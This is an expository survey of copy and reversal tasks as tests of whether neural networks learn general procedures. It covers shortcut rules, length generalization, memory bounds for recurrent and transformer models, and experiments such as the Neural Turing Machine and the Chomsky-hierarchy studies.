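# Copy and reversal tasks as tests of whether neural networks learn general procedures

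## What copy and reversal tests are and what they are meant to show

Researchers train and test neural networks on copy and reversal tasks to find out whether the networks learn a general procedure or a shortcut. In a copy task, the network reads a string of symbols and must output the same string, then stop. In a reversal task, it must output the symbols in the opposite order, then stop, so 8 3 6 1 becomes 1 6 3 8. A programmer could do either task with a line of code, but nobody writes the steps into a neural network. Instead, a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs match the right answers on a large set of example strings. The trained network may contain a general procedure, meaning one rule that gives the right output for every length and content, up to a stated limit of memory or of the amount of text it can take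 in. Or it may contain a shortcut, a rule that gives right outputs on the training inputs but fails on some other valid inputs.

Researchers still regularly use both tasks. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) includes them in a set of sixteen short tasks for comparing network designs. In its version, the network reads 128 symbols and a separator mark, and only the symbols it produces after the separator count towards its score. Reversal has several names in the literature, including "sequence reversal", "reverse" and "palindrome". The last is slightly misleading, since the input need not be a palindrome, although the input followed by the output always forms one.

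### Several rules that fit the same strings

Suppose a network is trained on strings of 1 to 20 letters from a to h and copies every one correctly. One rule that would explain this is a table that stores only the training strings and their copies. Another copies the first 20 symbols of any input and then stops. A third copies the letters a to h correctly but writes an a in place of any other symbol. The fourth is the true rule, which copies any input. All four rules give identical outputs on the training strings and differ only on other inputs.

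| Rule | Training string | New string, 12 letters from a to h | New string, 25 letters from a to h | New string, 12 letters, one of them z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Stops after 20 symbols | right | right | wrong | right |
| Knows only a to h | right | right | right | wrong |
| True rule | right | right | right | right |

Testing a network on new strings of a familiar kind rules out the stored table but not the other shortcuts, however many strings the experimenter uses. In general, if f is the true rule and r is a rival that agrees with f on all the training strings, a test rules out r only if it includes at least one string x for which r(x) ≠ f(x). For example, one string of 21 letters is enough to rule out the rule that stops after 20, but a million new strings of 12 letters are not. Researchers therefore test outside the training range,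 using lengths and kinds of strings that did not occur in training. Correct performance on strings longer than any in training is called length generalization.

Real datasets can be much narrower than the one in this example. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses 50,000 random strings for copying and 50,000 for reversal, all 6 symbols long and drawn from 20 symbols. There are 20^6, or 64 million, such strings, so the examples for each task cover less than 0.1 percent of them, and a network that had only memorized the examples would do badly on new strings. But a network could reverse all 64 million with a fixed recipe (output the sixth symbol, then the fifth, and so on) that would fail on a string of seven. High accuracy on this dataset would therefore be weak evidence of a general procedure, though that is not a defect in a dataset built for studying how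 networks represent sequences.

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a related task, counting from one number up to another. Networks trained on lengths from 1 up to some maximum still counted almost perfectly at double that maximum, while networks trained on a single length did not generalize at all. The range of lengths matters because each additional length in the training data excludes some rules that would otherwise have fitted the data.

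Networks can learn shortcuts from images as well as strings. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but could only guess when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify by location. The paper uses "shortcut" a little more narrowly than the definition above. It counts only rules that work on new examples of the familiar kind, and classes rules that fail even there as overfitting. This difference hardly matters for copying, because new strings are easy to generate and a network that has only stored a table of its training examples will fail on them immediately.

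Errors on such a test are more conclusive than correct outputs. An error at length 21 shows that the network lacks a rule that is right for every string of that length. Correct outputs at length 25 exclude the rule that stops after 20 but not one that stops after 30, and whatever the longest length tested, a rule that stops at some greater length remains possible. Trained networks also seldom match a row of the table exactly. Zhou and colleagues expect some decline at greater lengths even when a network has learned something close to the right algorithm, because training is noisy and the arithmetic has finite precision. An accuracy of 97 percent at twice the training length would therefore fit neither the true rule nor the rule that stops after 20, and the score alone would not show what the network had learned.

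### Why the tasks are so simple

Geirhos and colleagues point out that people turn to machine learning for complex problems because they mostly cannot write down the intended solution. For copying and reversal, people can write it down. To copy a sequence, a program outputs the first symbol, moves one place to the right, and repeats, then outputs an end mark after the last symbol. To reverse the sequence, it starts at the last symbol and moves left. Each input therefore has exactly one right answer, which a short program can check, whereas two competent readers may disagree about whether a network has summarized an article properly. The rule also has the form that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus demanded in 2001. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026) restates this requirement as an operation defined for every value of a variable, not only for a stored sample.

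The tasks also require no knowledge of the world, so whether a network can reverse q 7 m does not depend on which facts it has learned.

The supply of random strings is practically unlimited. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, tested a network with an external memory on strings of random eight-bit symbols. There are about 10^48 such strings of length 20, so a test string of that length will not repeat a training string by chance, though one of length 1 or 2 easily may. Zhou and colleagues used no fixed training set and drew new strings for every round of training.

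The experimenter can also vary length and content separately, by using longer strings over the same alphabet or new symbols in strings of the old length. A drop in accuracy then has fewer possible causes than it would in ordinary text. However, lengthening a random string over the same alphabet also makes it more repetitive. With eight letters, a random string of 12 contains on average about 0.9 pairs of matching two-letter runs, and a random string of 25 contains about 4.3. To change length alone, the experimenter must enlarge the alphabet or choose the strings to compensate.

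Copy and reversal tests are also cheap to run. Zuhri and colleagues note that finding out whether even a modest change to a network's design helps may require an expensive training run, and they offer their small tasks as unit tests, the programmer's term for short automatic checks on one component. They add that success on one task does not establish success across the broader capability. Even the largest systems can fail such tests. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, gave models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro strings that fitted comfortably within their input limits, and the models miscopied a substantial fraction of them. The strings were deliberately repetitive, so the result does not estimate how often such models miscopy everyday text, but it does show that a system capable of advanced mathematics can lack a reliable rule for copying.

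### How a network reads and writes a string

Networks of this kind work on tokens, the units that a program divides text into before the network receives it. In a commercial language model, a token is a word or part of a word (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). In purpose-built copy tests, each symbol is usually one token.

Most of these networks also write one token at a time. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, a program picks one (in these tests normally the most probable), and that token joins the input for the next step. To copy 8 3 6 1, the network first reads the string and the separator and outputs 8. It then reads the string, the separator and its own 8, and outputs 3. After two more steps it has produced 8 3 6 1 and has to output an end marker, a special symbol that means it has finished. Copying four symbols therefore takes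 five predictions, and an early mistake becomes part of the input for all the later ones. The end marker makes it possible to test whether the network stops in the right place.

Two families of network are common in this research. Recurrent networks, the first family, read the tokens in order and update an internal state after each one. The state is a list of numbers whose size doesn't grow with the input. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is the classic example, and Mamba is a newer design with the same property; both are fixed-state models. The state has to hold everything the network will need for the output. A random string has no patterns that would allow it to be compressed, so any finite state becomes too small at some length. This is one reason the definition of a general procedure mentions a limit.

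A transformer, the design behind most large language models, keeps a separate vector (a list of numbers) for every token in view. It combines them through attention, which in simplified form computes for position i the weighted sum

a_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} α_ij x_j

where x_j is the vector for the token at position j, and the weights α_ij are positive and add up to 1. The network computes each weight from a score for how well the token at j matches what position i is looking for. When the next output should be the 6 of 8 3 6 1, the network can put nearly all the weight on the place where the 6 stands and so carry that token over to the output.

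Matching by content alone would not distinguish two 6s in the same string. Transformers therefore add a positional encoding, which indicates where each token is in the sequence. The simplest kind gives each position its own vector, which starts out random and is learned along with the other weights. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, warn that the vectors for late positions may be poorly trained, since few examples reach that far. If the training strings in a copying task have at most 20 symbols, the longest example takes up 42 positions: 20 for the input, one for the separator, 20 for the output and one for the end marker. A string of 25 takes up 52. If every training example begins at position 1, the vectors for positions 43 to 52 are never trained, and the network may fail there whatever rule it has learned for the earlier positions. Zhou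 and colleagues avoided this by packing several examples into one long input and shifting them by random amounts, so that every position received training.

The transformer's design does not rule out length generalization. Zhou and colleagues observe that, positional encodings aside, a fixed set of weights defines an output for inputs of any length. Whether training produces weights that give the right output at every length has to be tested by experiment.

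### Two subjects with similar names

Language models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word, and people sometimes call this copying too. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi et al., 2026) counts extraction as successful if the model, given a prefix from a text, generates exactly the suffix from the same text. The most striking case in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley et al., 2025) is Llama 3.1 70B, which produced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the book's first few words, although most of the 14 models examined had not memorized most of the 200 books. The text Llama produced must have come from its weights, because the prompt did not contain it. In a copy test, by contrast, the input contains the entire answer, and if that answer is a long random string, the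 weights cannot have stored it.

Zuhri and colleagues make the same distinction between memorization and what they call recall. In a memorization task, the key 1 3 5 always goes with the value 2, and the network learns this in training. In a recall task, the same key may go with 2 in one input and 8 in the next, so the network has to get the value from the input. A test that asked a language model to copy a famous speech would not distinguish the two, because a correct output could come from either training or the input.

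The "reversal curse", named by Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) in *The Reversal Curse*, is a different problem, a failure with facts that training presents in only one direction. A model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may be unable to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" They trained a version of GPT-3 on invented facts in which a description came before a name. It supplied the name 96.7 percent of the time when given the description, but the description only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that standard next-token training left accuracy on reversed facts near zero, while training the model to fill in hidden parts of a statement raised it to between 17 and 100 percent, depending on the method and the set of facts.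 The gain disappeared when the hidden part never included the item that the reversed question asks for. Letting a model use context from both directions in a sentence is also not enough, according to the analyses reviewed in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

The difficulty in these experiments is retrieving a fact from the weights, not putting symbols in the opposite order. The right answer to the question about the first woman in space, for example, is "Valentina Tereshkova", spelled forwards. Berglund and colleagues report that when the statement is in the prompt, a model such as GPT-4 draws the reverse conclusion without trouble. A string reversal test always puts the material in the prompt, so a model's score on it doesn't show whether the model has the reversal curse.

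## Choosing a task: what copying, reversing and other list operations demand

Copying and reversal both return every input symbol exactly once, but in different orders, so a memory that suits one may not suit the other. Suppose a program reads the list 8 3 6 1, one symbol at a time. It could store the symbols in a queue, which adds items at the back and releases them from the front, or in a stack, which adds and releases items at the same end, called the top.

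| Step | Queue (front at left) | Queue's output | Stack (top at right) | Stack's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read 8 | 8 | | 8 | |
| Read 3 | 8 3 | | 8 3 | |
| Read 6 | 8 3 6 | | 8 3 6 | |
| Read 1 | 8 3 6 1 | | 8 3 6 1 | |
| Write | 3 6 1 | 8 | 8 3 6 | 1 |
| Write | 6 1 | 3 | 8 3 | 6 |
| Write | 1 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Write | empty | 1 | empty | 8 |
| Write | empty | end marker | empty | end marker |

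A program that stores its input in a queue outputs a copy (first in, first out), while one that uses a stack outputs a reversal (last in, first out). Neither program has to count, because it can stop when the queue or stack is empty. A program whose only expandable memory is one stack cannot copy strings of every length. To output the first item, it has to remove everything above it, and if the string is long enough, it has nowhere to put the removed items.

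Other list operations demand more. In repeat-copy, the input includes a number, and the program must output the string that many times. A queue can still do this if the program returns each symbol to the back after writing it, but the queue then never empties, so the program needs a counter to determine when to stop. Duplication is repeat-copy with the number fixed at two.

Removing duplicates is much less demanding. In the version used in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015), every symbol appears three times in a row, so 8 8 8 3 3 3 should become 8 3. A program can write one symbol in three as it reads, and never has to count past three. The shortcut of dropping any symbol that equals the one before it fails when the underlying string contains the same symbol twice in a row, since 8 8 8 8 8 8 should become 8 8. Zaremba and Sutskever call this task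 "DuplicatedInput", which is easy to confuse with "Duplicate String", the name other papers use for the task of writing a string twice.

### How the network may read the input

The demands also depend on how the network receives the string. Zaremba and Sutskever trained a network to move a reading head along an input tape, one place left or right at a time, and to decide at each step whether to write a symbol. Reversal in this setup needs no memory for the symbols, because the network can run the head to the end of the tape and write each symbol as it moves back. Their ForwardReverse task has the same inputs and correct outputs, but the head can only move forwards, so the network has to store the string in a separate memory and read it back in reverse.

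Zaremba and Sutskever tried two versions of the network. One, controlled by an ordinary LSTM, learned to copy and to remove duplicates but failed on both forms of reversal and on repeat-copy, where the number of copies was only ever two or three. The other had a built-in path that carried symbols straight from the input to the memory or the output, and it learned all five tasks. The researchers acknowledge that this path suits tasks that rearrange symbols and would not help with many others. Training also had to start with short strings and gradually lengthen them; otherwise the networks solved only strings of about five symbols.

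Their network copied strings of arbitrary length, but they give it little credit for this because the tape made the task very simple. The network only had to write the symbol under the head, move right and repeat. In *Learning Transductions and Alignments with RNN Seq2seq Models*, Wang (2023) reports that recurrent networks with a few hundred weights appeared to copy strings of 10,000 symbols when they wrote each symbol immediately after reading it. Networks with millions of weights that had to read the whole string before writing anything did not generalize in this way. A copy test therefore tests memory only if the network must read the whole input before writing and cannot go back to it afterwards.

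### How many bits a string takes up

A fixed-state model that has finished reading has only its state to work from. If two different strings leave it in the same state, it gives the same output for both, and at least one of those outputs is wrong. To copy every string of L symbols from an alphabet of D, the model therefore needs at least as many possible states as there are strings, which is D^L. A state of b bits has 2^b possible values, so

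2^b ≥ D^L, or b ≥ L log₂ D.

Each random letter carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits of information, so a model must store about 4,700 bits in its state to copy a string of 1,000 letters. Reversal requires the same number of bits, because different strings have different reversals. The model also reads its own output as it writes, but this gives it no extra information about the string, because the output came from the state.

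Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a version of this bound for random strings. A fixed-state model can correctly copy at most a fraction 2^b / D^L of them. Each missing bit halves that limit, so a model whose state is ten bits too small copies at most one string in 1,024. The proof does not restrict the number of weights or the computation behind each update, so a bigger network raises the limit only if its state is bigger too. They also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy random strings with an arbitrarily low error rate, and that the width it needs grows only with the logarithm of the length. The transformer copies by looking up short runs of symbols in the input, which remains available to it in full.

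The bound is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. Jelassi and colleagues note that a state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and current models have much larger states. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares several recent fixed-state designs at a matched size of 262,144 numbers per layer. At 16 bits per number, one layer could in principle hold about 270,000 such tokens, while the training sequences were only about 4,000 tokens long. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) derives a related limit on recall from the size of the state and the precision of its numbers, and includes DeltaNet and Kimi Linear among the designs it applies to. But the counting argument does not explain why a model of this kind miscopies a string of a few thousand tokens. The model may not have learned to use the available space,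 or its numbers may be too noisy to carry their full number of bits.

### The Neural Turing Machine

A 2014 experiment shows that having storage space does not guarantee that a network will use it well. Graves and colleagues built the Neural Turing Machine by connecting a small network, the controller, to a memory of 128 locations with 20 numbers in each. At every step the controller chooses where to read and write by spreading weights over the locations. It can choose by content, finding the stored vector most similar to one it supplies, or by position, moving one place along from its previous focus. The choices are slightly blurred so that ordinary training methods can adjust them. The researchers tested two versions, with about 17,000 and 68,000 parameters, against a plain LSTM with about 1.35 million.

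Each training string had 1 to 20 random eight-bit vectors and was followed by a marker. The networks received no input while writing, so they had to recall the whole string. Graves and colleagues then tested the networks on strings of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 120 vectors, with no further training.

The LSTM reproduced strings of up to 20 vectors almost perfectly but deteriorated rapidly on longer ones. It did worse than the rule that stops after 20 symbols, which would have got the first 20 right. As the strings grew longer, the correct stretch at the beginning of the LSTM's output became shorter. Lack of space is an implausible reason, since a string of 21 vectors contains 168 bits and the LSTM had three layers of 256 units each.

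The Neural Turing Machine made very few mistakes on sequences of up to 50 vectors. At length 120 it made a few more isolated errors and one of a different kind, in which it wrote a vector twice and so put everything after it one place late. It could not have succeeded above length 128, because its position in memory wraps around at the last location and new vectors overwrite the old ones. The definition of a general procedure allows for this kind of memory limit.

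To find out what the network was doing, Graves and colleagues recorded where it wrote and read while it copied a test string. They summarize its behaviour as a loop:

1. Go to a starting location.
2. Until the marker arrives, write each input vector and move one place on.
3. Return to the starting location.
4. Read a vector, output it, move one place on, and repeat.

The network read from the same locations it had written to, in the same order, and retrieved the vectors it had stored there. This is good evidence that it used a copying loop on the recorded string, but weaker evidence that it does so on other strings, and the duplicated vector at length 120 shows that it did not execute the loop exactly. The design also supplied part of the procedure, since moving to the next location is a built-in memory operation. The paper reports that building in access by position was essential for some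 forms of generalization. Training still had to discover how to combine the parts, though this is a smaller achievement than inventing them.

In Graves and colleagues' copy task, the correct output was the string alone, without an end marker, so the network never had to show that it could stop. Their repeat-copy task did require an end marker. The LSTM and the Neural Turing Machine both learned the training strings perfectly, which had up to 10 vectors and up to 10 repetitions. When the researchers doubled first the length and then the number of repetitions, the LSTM failed both tests. The Neural Turing Machine handled the longer strings almost perfectly and kept repeating well past ten copies, but it lost count and output the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. Graves and colleagues suspect this happened because they supplied the number of repetitions as a single quantity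 rescaled to the training range, which does not extend easily to larger values. The network had learned to repeat a string without learning to count repetitions in general, and a test that ignored the end marker would not have revealed this.

### Transformers and fixed-state models compared

Ten years later, Jelassi and colleagues found the same weakness in newer fixed-state models. They trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million weights to copy random strings of letters, along with an LSTM of 40 million, the largest they could train successfully. For strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, and the LSTM did not learn the task. They also trained all three designs until they copied strings of up to 50 letters perfectly, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The exact-match accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to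 zero almost as soon as the strings were longer than those in training. The transformers declined gradually, and one with a positional encoding chosen for the purpose remained almost perfect up to 1,000. A string of 60 letters takes up fewer than 300 bits, so the fixed-state models again failed on strings much smaller than their state could hold.

A second task in the same paper separates memory from other difficulties. The network receives a short run of symbols as a key and must output the symbols that follow that run in a longer string. If the key comes after the string, the network must already have stored the whole string, and the fixed-state models did badly on strings longer than those in training. The fixed-state models generalized perfectly when the key came first, because the network can then detect it while reading the string and ignore the rest. In that version they did better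 than some of the transformers.

Random strings also matter because natural text is compressible. Jelassi and colleagues tested language models with up to 2.8 billion weights and found that even the smallest transformer copied passages of natural text better than the largest Mamba. When the words were shuffled, both kinds of model copied less accurately, but Mamba's accuracy fell more, and the largest Mamba copied no 300-token passage correctly.

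These comparisons date from early 2024. Fixed-state models have improved since, though there is little evidence on copying. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) trained Mamba-2 on the same copy task and tested it on strings of 300 symbols, more than three times the training length. The model scored 0.27 out of 1. It scored 0.47 when trained with State Passing, which starts the network from the state left by another sequence instead of from a blank one. Because only the training changed, the improvement supports the view that the older failures were largely failures of learning. Still, 0.47 is far below what a general copying procedure would score.

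Fixed-state models can outperform attention models on tasks that require less memory. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) trained three language models on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested whether they could find a single item hidden in a longer text. At twice the training length, the attention model found it 12 percent of the time, the Mamba model 76 percent and a hybrid of the two 53 percent. At sixteen times the training length, the attention model's success rate was zero and the Mamba model's was 22 percent. The paper attributes the attention layers' failure to positional encodings that did not occur in training, whereas a recurrent state uses none. Finding one item takes up little of the state, so a model can do well on this task and still copy poorly.

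Hybrid models are meant to combine both advantages. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that one Mamba layer followed by one attention layer can solve a selective copying task, in which a number in the input gives the distance back to the symbol to copy. The Mamba layer keeps track of the latest number, and the attention layer fetches the symbol. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. To copy a full string of L symbols directly, a model has to look back L + 1 places, and the hybrid version of Gated DeltaNet-2 can attend to about the last 2,000 tokens. For longer strings, it would have to pass the symbols along through its layers or rely on its fixed-size state.

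Some published copying scores also come from an easier task. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) tests DeltaNet and a standard attention model on natural text with teacher forcing, which means that the model is given the correct preceding tokens at every step, even if it would have written different ones. The model can then predict some tokens from the wording alone, even if it has never seen the passage, so the paper measures recall as the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy without it. Teacher forcing also weakens the memory bound, because the correct tokens supply information that the state may have lost.

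### Stacks, tapes and the Chomsky hierarchy

If the kind of memory determines which tasks a network can learn, networks with a stack should learn to reverse a list but not to duplicate it. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) tested this prediction in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* with 20,910 trained models on 15 tasks. The hierarchy, devised by the linguist Noam Chomsky, ranks sets of strings by the machine needed to recognize their members. Regular sets need only a fixed number of internal states. Context-free sets also need a stack, and context-sensitive sets need a tape as long as the input, on which the machine can move freely. Delétang and colleagues placed reversal at the stack level and duplication at the tape level.

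They trained every network on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of 41 to 500. There were only two symbols, and the score is the average share of output symbols that were right, so guessing earns 50 percent. These are the best results from ten random starting points and several training settings:

| Network | Reversal | Duplication |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 62.0 | 50.3 |
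| LSTM | 60.9 | 57.6 |
| Transformer | 62.3 | 52.8 |
| Recurrent network with a stack | 100.0 | 52.8 |
| Recurrent network with a tape | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The pattern fits the prediction closely. Delétang and colleagues inspected the networks that had a stack and found that these networks reversed the input as expected, pushing each symbol until the input ended and then popping until the stack was empty.

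However, the perfect scores depend partly on the set-up. The network received one blank token for each symbol it had to write, which gave it the length of the answer, so the test did not cover whether it could stop at the right point. The tape network could also jump left or right by exactly the length of the input in a single step. To write a string twice, a network has to return to the beginning of it, and this jump takes it most of the way. The researchers also enlarged the stack and the tape by hand for the longer tests.

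The low scores need equally careful interpretation. The 52.8 percent describes the particular transformers and training that Delétang and colleagues used. Later work showed that transformers can learn to copy well beyond their training range. Zhou and colleagues reported positive results on length generalization, and another transformer copied 1,000 letters after training on 50. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that a failure to find suitable weights does not show that none exist.

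Tanneberg, Rueckert and Peters (2021), in *Evolutionary Training and Abstraction Yields Algorithmic Generalization of Neural Computers*, built more of the procedure into the design. They trained a network with an external memory on problems up to difficulty level 10 and tested it up to level 1,000. All 15 training runs produced a network that reversed perfectly at level 1,000, compared with 14 for copying and 12 for repeat-copy. An earlier memory network, trained by the usual method for 500,000 steps, typically got no further than level 5 on either copying or reversal. Two of its 15 runs reversed perfectly at level 10, but none did at level 100. The 2021 networks, trained on binary numbers, also worked on decimal numbers once the researchers replaced the components that handle the data.

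But this memory can move directly from one item to the item written just after or just before it, which are the basic steps of copying and reversal. The training signal also covered every step of the computation and not only the final output. A perfect score at level 1,000 is strong evidence that these networks contain a procedure that extends far beyond training. It is weaker evidence about whether a general-purpose network would find such a procedure from examples of inputs and outputs.

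### When reversal is easier than copying

In the hierarchy, reversal ranks below duplication, and Wang found a related order in networks with no stack or tape. He compared identity (copying), reversal, total reduplication (writing the string twice) and quadratic copying (writing it as many times as it has symbols). The networks were recurrent encoder-decoders, in which one network reads the entire string and passes its final state to a second, which writes the output. Some also had attention, which gave the second network access to every state of the first. Wang trained them on strings of 6 to 15 letters and tested them on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 1 to 5 and 16 to 30 letters. The table gives the exact-match accuracy of the LSTM versions in percent, from the best of three runs.

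| Task | Output for abc | No attention, lengths 6–15 | No attention, other lengths | Attention, lengths 6–15 | Attention, other lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | cba | 92.9 | 12.4 | 99.9 | 25.8 |
| Identity | abc | 77.6 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 36.4 |
| Total reduplication | abcabc | 55.2 | 6.2 | 99.6 | 20.3 |
| Quadratic copying | abcabcabc | 38.0 | 0.2 | 73.9 | 6.1 |

Without attention, reversal was the easiest task for all three types of recurrent network that Wang tried. Wang attributes this to the distance between reading a symbol and writing it. With 8 3 6 1 and one separator, a copying network writes each symbol five steps after reading it. A reversing network writes the 1 after two steps, the 6 after four, the 3 after six and the 8 after eight. The average is five in both cases, but reversal includes some short gaps, which are easier for recurrent networks to learn in training.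 Once the network has learned those, it has a partial solution to build on. Memory capacity can't explain the difference, since copying and reversal need the same number of bits. The difference almost disappeared on familiar lengths when Wang added attention, which gives the writing network access to every earlier state.

Attention did not produce length generalization. The figures for other lengths slightly overstate how well the networks handled longer strings, because 5 of those 20 lengths are shorter than the training strings. A network that got all the short strings right and all the long ones wrong would score 25 percent. In preliminary work, Wang trained networks with attention on lengths 11 to 30 and 41 to 60. They handled lengths 31 to 40, which were missing from training, but not lengths above 60.

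Quadratic copying revealed another network that could repeat a string but not stop at the right point. Wang took the simple recurrent networks with attention that had trained on this task and tested them on making 40 copies of each string. None of their outputs was entirely correct, but on strings of familiar length, the best network's first error came, on average, after 96 percent of the output. It had learned to repeat the input periodically without counting the copies.

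### Transforming a string and recognizing one

The Chomsky hierarchy, the theory behind these rankings, classifies recognizers, which are machines that read a string and accept or reject it. Delétang and colleagues instead trained networks to turn one string into another. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) object to this mismatch in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*. They argue that Delétang's experiments are evidence about a similar hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well.

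Copying is easier than reversal as a transformation but harder as a recognition task. A machine with a fixed number of internal states that may write as it reads can copy a string of any length by repeating each symbol, but it cannot reverse one unless it can also move backwards over the input. To check whether the second half of a string is the reverse of the first, a machine needs a stack, whereas checking whether it is a copy requires something more powerful. Wang points out that his results without attention agree with the order for recognition, in which reversal is easier. That makes sense for networks that read the whole input before they write, because they cannot copy each symbol as they read it.

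Delétang and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They say that their ranking, strictly speaking, applies to transformations, and argue that the machines are the same as those used for recognition, with outputs added. They also avoid recognition for a practical reason: nobody has a general way to generate a sufficient set of wrong strings to train on. If a wrong string is made of two random halves, for instance, the halves differ so obviously that a network can reject it without having learned much.

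Butoi and colleagues dealt with this by making half of their candidate wrong strings from correct ones with a few random edits. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. In the experiments closest to those of Delétang and colleagues, the transformer was the worst at recognizing reversals, averaging 64 percent accuracy to the LSTM's 74. It had narrowly beaten both recurrent networks in Delétang and colleagues' best scores for producing reversals. When Butoi and colleagues selected the best models using strings of up to 80 symbols, the recurrent networks reached 95 percent on both reversals and copies, while the transformer reached 87 percent on reversals and 86 percent on copies. None was perfect on either task.

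Different designs thus did best at producing a reversal and at recognizing one, although the two studies also differed in network size and training. Butoi and colleagues did not include networks with stacks or tapes, so their retest is not evidence for or against the prediction about those networks.

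## Choosing test inputs: longer strings, new symbols and regular patterns

Ordinary held-out strings come from the same generator as the training strings. Testing on them can show that a network has not just memorized the training strings, but not that its rule works beyond what the generator normally produces. The rule might fail on strings longer than any in training, on symbols in positions where they never occurred during training, or on strings with regular patterns. To test for these failures, the experimenter has to change the length, symbols or structure of the strings, preferably one at a time.

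### Longer and shorter strings

In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) trained each transformer on one editing task, using strings of 11 to 15 binary digits. They tested the networks on new strings of the same lengths, on shorter strings and on strings of 16 to 20 digits. The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent.

| Task | Lengths 0–10 | Lengths 11–15 | Lengths 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
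| Copy | 62.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Add a symbol at the end | 59.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Add a symbol at the start | 41.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Remove the first symbol | 52.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Remove the last symbol | 0.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Reverse | 0.0 | 84.4 | 0.0 |

The perfect scores in the middle column are weaker evidence than they look. The 28,000 training strings covered 44 percent of the 63,488 binary strings of 11 to 15 digits, so most test strings closely resembled some training strings. The zeros for longer strings are striking because some of those strings were probably only one digit longer than the longest in training. If the researchers sampled evenly from all strings of 16 to 20 digits, about 30 of the 1,000 test strings had 16 digits, and the copying network got none of them right.

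In copying and reversal, the input and output have the same length, so these results do not show which of the two lengths the networks had overfitted. To separate them, Variš and Bojar also trained English-to-Czech translation models, in the same paper, on sentence pairs grouped by the length of the Czech side. Models trained on short sentences produced short translations whatever the input, and those trained on long sentences produced translations up to ten times too long, so the networks had learned how long an output usually is. When the researchers built long training examples by joining sentences of 11 to 30 tokens, the models did about as well on long sentences as one trained on real long sentences.

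Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, tested copying and reversal with very small transformers trained on strings of up to 40 symbols. Networks trained only to copy could also copy strings shorter than those in training. They mostly gained this ability after their accuracy within the training range had stopped improving, so stopping training early may lead experimenters to underestimate generalization. All the networks failed as soon as the strings were longer than those in training. The copies were mostly correct but ended too soon, while the reversals were wrong from the start. The reversal result is harder to interpret because these networks had one layer, and earlier theoretical work suggests that reversal needs two.

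#### Failures caused by position codes

A network can also fail on longer strings because it wasn't trained on the codes for the later positions, even if it has learned the right rule. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by shifting their training examples to random positions.

In one version of their test, Zavoral and colleagues padded every input and output to 70 tokens, so the late positions occurred in training. The networks still switched from copying to padding at about the old limit, so untrained position codes cannot be the whole explanation. This control is only partial, because the late positions had only ever contained padding and the networks had no practice in copying symbols there.

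Another possible remedy is a relative positional encoding, which represents the distance between two tokens instead of each token's position. Variš and Bojar consider this promising because of earlier translation experiments. However, longer strings can require new distances as well as new positions. Wen and colleagues point out that in copying, the distance between an output symbol and its source depends on the length of the input. With one separator, the distance is n + 1 places for every symbol in a string of n symbols. Training on lengths 1 to 20 therefore covers distances of 2 to 21, but a string of 25 symbols requires a distance of 26 for every symbol.

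In reversal, by contrast, the kth output symbol stands 2k places after its source, however long the string is. Training on lengths 1 to 20 covers the even distances from 2 to 40, which is enough for the first 20 symbols of a reversed string of 25. A network that relied entirely on relative distance could therefore begin a long reversal correctly and go wrong near the end, but might fail on a long copy from the first symbol. The prediction is the opposite for a network that relies on absolute positions, because the first symbols of a long copy come from familiar positions, while those of a long reversal come from unfamiliar ones. The experimenter needs to know which encoding the network uses before drawing conclusions from where the errors occur.

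#### Setting the lengths

Training lengths have to vary because a single length permits very simple shortcuts. If every training string has 20 symbols, a network can copy them all by outputting the symbol 21 places back, but this rule fails at any other length. The training set should also include short strings, since the networks that saw only lengths 11 to 15 were unreliable below 11 as well as above 15.

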